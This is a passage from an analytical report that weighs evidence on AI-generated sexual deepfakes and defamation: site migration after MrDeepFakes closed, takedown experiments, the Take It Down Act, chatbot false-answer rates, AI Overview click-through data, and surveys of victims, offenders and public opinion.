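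The paper describes the rise mainly as users moving from one site to another, but its numbers make it unlikely that this explains the whole increase. MrDeepFakes had 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 134 a week. The two unnamed sites together gained about 840 a week. If everyone who posted on MrDeepFakes had moved there and kept posting at the same average rate, they would account for about a sixth of the increase. MrDeepFakes would have had to be about six times as busy at the end as it was on average to account for all of it. Some former viewers may have started to post once they had to look elsewhere. Better and cheaper image tools are another likely cause, and the comparison with ordinary pornography sections can't rule them out, because those sections would not grow when deepfake software improves.

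The study gives good evidence that neither the prospect of a federal criminal ban nor the loss of the biggest site made deepfakes rarer on the sites that remained. It doesn't measure the share of blocked users who go elsewhere, which the economic argument depends on. Measuring that would require following the same people from site to site, perhaps by matching usernames. The study also covers only people who post. Most MrDeepFakes users only watched, so its closure may have sharply cut the audience for a given video even while the number of videos rose.

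The study also examined the announcement of a law rather than its enforcement, since the first conviction under the Act came almost a year later and platforms had no duty to remove content until May 2026. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro saw no sign that any of the three sites was taking deepfakes down.

### Copyright notices and the 48-hour duty

The clearest experiment on removal predates the federal law. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, made 50 realistic nude images of people who do not exist and posted them on X from ten accounts. They reported 25 through X's form for non-consensual nudity and 25 through copyright notices, which American law requires platforms to act on promptly to avoid liability. X removed all 25 images reported through copyright notices within 25 hours and temporarily suspended the accounts that had posted them. It removed none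 of the other 25 in three weeks and did not penalize the accounts that had posted them.

The sample was only 50 images, but the result is very unlikely to be due to chance. Each reporting route covered five accounts, and X may have treated all the images from one account alike, so it is safer to count ten accounts than 50 images. If the route had made no difference, a split this clean between the ten accounts would occur by chance only once in 252 tries. The images were similar and on the same platform, which suggests that the reporting route caused the difference.

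Why the reporting route made a difference is less certain. Li and colleagues attribute it to the law behind copyright notices, which is the obvious difference, and call for a similar law for intimate images. But a copyright notice also requires the sender's full name and address, which may make a platform take it more seriously, and X may have had a better-staffed copyright team. The experiment also covered only X. In practice, most victims can't rely on copyright, a problem that *A Law of One's Own* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), from the same group, examines.

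The audit may no longer describe X accurately. The researchers did the work two years before its formal publication, which was due in October 2026, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*. Since 19 May 2026, the Take It Down Act has given intimate-image reports a legal deadline too.

Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*, the first check after the change, reviewed 16 apps and platforms three times in the week up to the deadline. It found some way to report a deepfake on all but one, Apple's App Store. On several services the option was hard to find. Bluesky put it under "adult content" and seemed to require an account, which a victim may not have. A student's review that Indicator cites found that ads for paid removal services could push the official forms down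 in search results.

Having a request form doesn't show that a platform acts on the requests. Axios' *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (2026) reported that all the major platforms had set up a process, but that advocates still couldn't see how they decided what to take down. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* urged companies to add takedown figures to the transparency reports that many already publish. By early December 2026, no platform or regulator appears to have released enough data to show how many valid requests platforms receive, how often they meet the deadline, or how often they remove content wrongly.

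The Michigan experiment would also be hard to repeat. Under the Act, a valid request must come from the person in the picture or someone acting for her, and must state that she did not consent. A person who does not exist can't make that request, and a volunteer who let researchers post a fake of her would have to lie about her consent. The FTC is in a better position because it can demand a platform's records and has a website where victims report failures. A sample of a few hundred requests, with the time each arrived and the time the picture came down, would be enough to answer the main question.

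### False sentences and unread sources

There is much less data on invented accusations in text. In April 2025 OpenAI published its models' results on PersonQA, its own test of factual questions about people. The older model o1 gave false answers to 16% of the questions, o3 to 33% and o4-mini to 48%. Those models are now long out of date, and even at the time the figures would have been of little use to someone falsely accused of a crime. The test covers people whose lives are publicly documented, and it counts a wrong birthplace the same as an invented burglary. A plaintiff suing over negligent design would need to know how often a chatbot attributes a crime to an ordinary person who has committed none. An operator could measure this cheaply by asking its chatbot about a few thousand volunteers, but no operator seems to have published such a test.

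The evidence is better on whether readers follow the links in Google's AI Overviews. The Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked a link inside the AI summary on only 1% of their visits to search pages with one. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

The comparison between 8% and 15% doesn't prove that summaries cause people to stop reading, because Google chooses which searches get one, and those may be easy questions that need no further reading. The 1% figure doesn't depend on that comparison, and it supports Judge Durkin's doubts, in the Keene case, that the links protect the person described. If 2,000 people had read that Keene was serving life without parole, about 20 would have opened a source at that rate. Some readers may check in other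 ways, however, and Pew's figure is an average over every kind of search. A person about to hire somebody might check more carefully than a person who is merely curious. As the case goes on, Keene's lawyers can ask for Google's logs, which would show how many people clicked through from the summaries about him.

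## Surveys of victims, offenders and the public

Counts of images and takedowns cover only activity that someone can observe. Researchers need surveys to learn how many people have suffered this kind of abuse, how many have committed it, and whether offenders considered the law. Nearly all the surveys concern sexual fakes, so they provide little evidence about other AI-generated defamation and abuse.

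### The ten-country baseline

*Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) reports a YouGov survey of 16,693 adults in ten countries, with at least 1,600 in each, conducted in May and June 2023. Of the respondents, 2.2% said someone had made, shared or threatened to share deepfake pornography of them since they turned 18, and 1.8% admitted doing at least one of these things themselves.

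Those figures are low partly because of the wording. The researchers first asked about sexual images that someone had digitally altered, then whether the material was a video, and then whether the video was a deepfake. Fake still photographs, which nudification tools usually make, did not count. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025), which uses the same survey, reports that 8.0% said someone had altered an image of them to make it nude or sexual, while only 1.2% said someone had made a deepfake video of them. The larger figure includes ordinary photo editing, but the same people answered both questions in one sitting, and the rates differ almost sevenfold depending on the definition.

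Umbach and colleagues also compared countries. Seven of the ten had no law against such fakes at the time.

| Country | Law on sexual fakes, mid-2023 | Victims | Admitted offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Civil scheme, offences in some states | 3.7% | 2.4% |
| South Korea | National offence | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| United States | Offences in four states | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Mexico | None | 2.9% | 1.2% |
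| France | None | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| Spain | None | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| Denmark | None | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Netherlands | None | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Poland | None | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Belgium | None | 0.7% | 0.3% |

On a simple average, 2.1% of respondents admitted offending in the three countries with some law, compared with 0.7% in the other seven. Umbach and colleagues conclude that the laws are not enough to deter people. The table is good evidence that passing a law does not by itself make the abuse rare, but weak evidence about what enforcement could achieve.

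The main problem is that respondents reported everything they had done since age 18. A man who made a deepfake in 2019 and stopped when his state banned it in 2020 still counts as an offender in 2023, so even a law that ended all offending immediately would leave the figure unchanged for years. Legislatures are also more likely to act where the problem is already serious, which would produce the same pattern even if the laws worked. The four states with an offence, California, New York, Georgia and Virginia, contain less than a quarter of the US population. The South Korean answers predate the police campaign that began in August 2024.

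However, people are probably less willing to admit to something that is a crime where they live, so the true gap between the two groups of countries may be wider than the table shows.

Umbach and colleagues add that a law can deter only people who know about it, and that very few offenders had faced prosecution. Only 28.1% of respondents knew even a little about deepfake pornography, so the researchers infer that few knew the relevant law, though they did not ask about it directly.

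### Later surveys of adults

Umbach and Henry worked on a second survey, of 7,231 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* that 3.2% of respondents admitted making, sharing or threatening to share AI-generated sexual images of someone without consent. The rate was 6.1% in Britain, 3.5% in Australia and 2.6% in the United States. The overall figure is close to the American one, presumably because the researchers weighted each country by population.

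Results on victims, apparently from the same survey, came out in November 2026. According to Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026), 7% of respondents had experienced such abuse since turning 18, and almost 87% of those said it had affected their health, relationships, work or finances.

Abuse has very probably grown, since the tools have become cheaper and easier to use, but the 2.2% and 7% figures do not establish that it tripled in about three years. The second survey counted photographs as well as videos and drew its respondents from a different company's panel. Admitted offending in the United States was 2.6% in both surveys. The second survey's broader definition should have raised that rate even if nobody's behaviour had changed, so differences between the two samples must be affecting the result.

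Both companies used panels of people who sign up to take surveys. Careless answers matter little when a survey asks about something common, but they can distort the figures for something rare. Suppose that 2.2% of a sample have offended and another 1% tick "yes" without reading the question. The survey then finds a rate of 3.2%, and almost a third of the people it counts as offenders did not read the question. The companies screen for careless answers, though no screening is perfect. Offenders who lie lower the figure, and nobody knows which error is larger.

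Men reported being victims more often than women (10.2% against 3.8%), but in counts of custom models, nearly all the real people depicted are women. Both can be true because a survey counts each person once, whereas one actress may appear in thousands of pictures and is unlikely to be on a survey panel. Umbach and colleagues suggest that blackmailers target men more often, using pictures that never appear on a public site. Women may also be less likely to find out that they are victims. Among those who did know, women reported more fear and more damage to their health.

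### What offenders say about their motives

In the three-country survey, people who made the images most often said they wanted to try out the technology or show off, and people who shared them most often called it fun or a joke. But 22% of creators and 26% of sharers wanted to destroy the reputation of the person depicted, and 12% of creators and 20% of sharers did it for money. These percentages are based on a few hundred people at most.

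The experimenters gain little (they have a small b in the deterrence condition), so a refusal by the software or a modest risk of being caught might stop them. Either is less likely to stop the minority who want to ruin somebody. Spreaker's *Snap Deepfake Study and Safe AI Guidance*, a note for a podcast episode, reports that a global study by Snap, the company behind Snapchat, put the share of young deepfake makers with harmful reasons at 35%. That figure covers deepfakes in general, and people who want to embarrass a friend may not describe their reason as harmful.

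G. Lorca and Puente-Bienvenido (2026), in *AI altered explicit imagery abuse*, analysed an online survey of 1,210 people in Spain aged 16 to 29, conducted in June and July 2024. Respondents could report making fake sexual content of people close to them, seeing someone around them do it, or neither. The researchers expected those aged 16 to 19 to be the most likely offenders, but the older respondents were. This matters for liability because a 27-year-old has wages and an adult's criminal responsibility. The survey did not cover schoolchildren under 16, the group that worries police most.

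The Spanish data showed two kinds of motive, social ones, including attention, trolling and flirting, and carelessness, such as not having thought about the consequences. The survey questioned people who had committed any kind of sexual abuse through technology, so this finding may not describe deepfake makers specifically. Still, a longer sentence will do little to deter people who don't think about consequences.

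Researchers in Australia interviewed offenders at greater length. Monash Lens' *Inside the minds of deepfake abusers* reports that they interviewed ten offenders and 15 victims, and that none of the offenders had faced legal consequences. Many offenders said the abuse had been a joke, blamed the victim or denied it outright, according to Monash University's *New report uncovers perpetrator and victim perspectives on sexualised deepfake abuse*. Offenders awaiting trial are unlikely to volunteer for such interviews, so this sample can't be used to estimate the chance of being caught. The interviews do show how offenders can regard the abuse as wrong in general while excusing their own.

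### Thorn's surveys of young people

The adult surveys leave out the schoolchildren who appear in many of the cases. Thorn, an American non-profit that builds software to protect children from sexual abuse, has surveyed minors every year since 2019. Its *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026) surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 9 to 17 online in November and December 2025, but asked only the 657 teenagers about deepfake nudes. Of these, 4% said someone had made a deepfake nude of them, 2% said they had made one of somebody else, and 7% said they had seen one of another young person. A further 13% weren't sure whether they had seen one.

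Two per cent of 657 is about 13 people. Girls admitted it slightly more often than boys, at 3% against 1%, but a difference of a few respondents is too small to outweigh the pattern in police and school cases. Thorn also reached the children through their parents, who had to consent, and boys may be less frank on a survey that a parent has passed to them. Thorn thinks under-reporting is likely.

*1 in 8 Teens Know Someone Targeted by Deepfake Nudes* (2025) reports an earlier Thorn survey of 1,200 young people. About 12.5% of teenagers knew a victim, and 6% said they had been victims themselves. If 6% is right, and a teenager has 30 friends and would hear about any case among them, the chance of knowing at least one victim is 1 − 0.94³⁰, or about 84%. Victims cluster in particular schools, which explains part of the gap between 84% and 12.5%, but many victims must also have kept quiet, unless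 the 6% is too high.

The same survey found that 2% of respondents, about two dozen people, had made a deepfake nude. Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes and Young People* reports that these respondents described the tools as easy to get. That is consistent with the case for making app stores and social networks act as gatekeepers, though two dozen people are too few to rank the places where they found the software. Thorn also reports that many young people are still unclear about the legal consequences, and police in Seoul heard the same from young suspects.

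### What victims do

Suits and prosecutions usually begin with a victim's complaint. The best figures on how many victims complain come from the ten-country survey, but they cover every kind of image-based abuse, including abuse that uses real pictures. Of the 3,189 victims in *Prevalence and Impacts*, 38.8% had reported their most serious experience to the police, an online safety agency, a website or a search engine. Another 14.3% had only told someone they knew, 30.9% had told nobody, and the rest preferred not to say.

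Victims who reported could choose several reasons for doing so. The most common was to have the images removed (36.3%), followed by having the offender punished (32.5%), seeing the offender face the legal system (27.3%) and finding out who was responsible (24.3%). The gap between removal and punishment is within the margin of error. The survey did not list compensation as a reason or count consulting a lawyer as reporting, so it can't show how many victims want money or would sue.

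The figures give a rough limit on how often the law could be used to punish anyone. About 13% of victims (38.8% × 32.5%) made a report because they wanted punishment. Adding those who wanted legal proceedings raises this to 23%, assuming no one chose both. So even among people who know that they are victims, at least three-quarters did not set out to have the offender punished. Some reports made for other reasons will still lead to a prosecution, but many of the rest went only to a website.

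Victims stayed silent because they were ashamed, because the abuse was long past, or because they thought reporting would not help. Some believed they had no case unless the offender had shared the picture. One Dutch woman wrote: "Nothing was ever posted online, so I couldn't do anything." England's creation offence and Minnesota's ban on the tools both address pictures that are made but never shared, while the Take It Down Act does not. For every action on the survey's list, more of the people who took it called it unhelpful than helpful. Stevens (2026), in *Without centring victim-survivors, image-based abuse laws fall short*, adds that victims want different things from the law and that their wishes change over time, which a single questionnaire can't capture.

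Individual cases left open how many victims know the offender. In the survey, most did, and almost half named a current or former partner. This probably overstates the share among all victims, because those who learn of the abuse often hear of it from the offender or a mutual friend. But offenders in the later three-country survey, whose answers don't depend on whether the victim found out, also said they had most often targeted current or former partners. For this large group of victims, the main obstacle may be having to accuse someone they have lived with.

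Young victims seem even less likely to go to an authority. Cubitt, Logos and colleagues (2026), in *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help-seeking*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,894 Australians aged 16 to 18. According to EducationHQ's *AI has entered online child sexual victimisation space*, about 19% of victims had told an AI chatbot, and about 13% had told a teacher, doctor, counsellor, police officer or helpline. More than a third had told no human. *Sword and shield* (Kelly, 2026) specifies that the comparison concerns sexual extortion or solicitation that involved AI. At least one respondent in 25 (about 76 people) had experienced online sexual abuse involving AI or had a close friend who had, so the percentages for victims may describe only a few dozen people.

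Chatbot operators could direct a child who describes such abuse to a removal service. Children do use these services. The Internet Watch Foundation is a charity that gets child sexual abuse material taken offline. Its *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* reports that hundreds of British under-18s who sought help over sexual images of themselves said the images were fake or manipulated.

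### Whom the public would hold responsible

Umbach and colleagues asked all 16,693 respondents whether various acts should be crimes, on a scale from −2 ("definitely should not") to 2 ("definitely should"). Sharing a deepfake of an ordinary person scored 0.27 lower than sharing a real intimate image, and making one scored 0.56 lower than secretly filming someone. Viewing a deepfake scored 0.68 lower than sharing it. Whether the victim was famous made almost no difference to the scores.

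The later survey, *‘It’s still abuse’* (Henry, Beard and Given, 2026), used short invented scenarios. It found strong condemnation overall, but respondents judged a fake made for private use less harshly than one made for others to see. They also thought it worse to target a partner than a celebrity. Ball's proposal to punish distribution but leave creation legal also treats private use more leniently, though rating it "less unacceptable" does not amount to supporting its legalisation.

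Respondents rated making, buying, sharing and watching the material, but not supplying the software, so the scores don't show whether the public would rather pursue the user or the company. Some raised the question unprompted. A Dutch man wrote that platforms should remove the material immediately and that both its maker and its distributor should be punished. In more than half of the South Korean comments, respondents demanded stronger laws. But only 7.8% of respondents wrote a relevant comment, and people with strong views are the most likely to do so.

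According to Zheng's *One in seven adults have experienced someone threaten to share their intimate*, Google gave Nicola Henry of RMIT University in Melbourne two grants, the first for the ten-country work and the second for research on AI-generated intimate images. Umbach works at Google, which runs a search engine and sells image generators. The papers suggest that creation tools should block such images, and Henry has called on technology companies to do more to prevent the abuse. Still, Google has an interest in the results, and the surveys it funded did not ask respondents to rate its responsibility. Thorn also has an interest, because it builds protective software.

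A useful poll would make people choose between holding creators, platforms or AI companies liable. Asked about each separately, most respondents would probably say that all three should be, which is roughly the position of the 2024 open letter. The harder question is who should pay when the creator has no money and got round the company's filter. Answers would probably also differ between a nudification site and a general chatbot, so a poll that asked only about "AI companies" would miss the distinction that legislators most need to draw.
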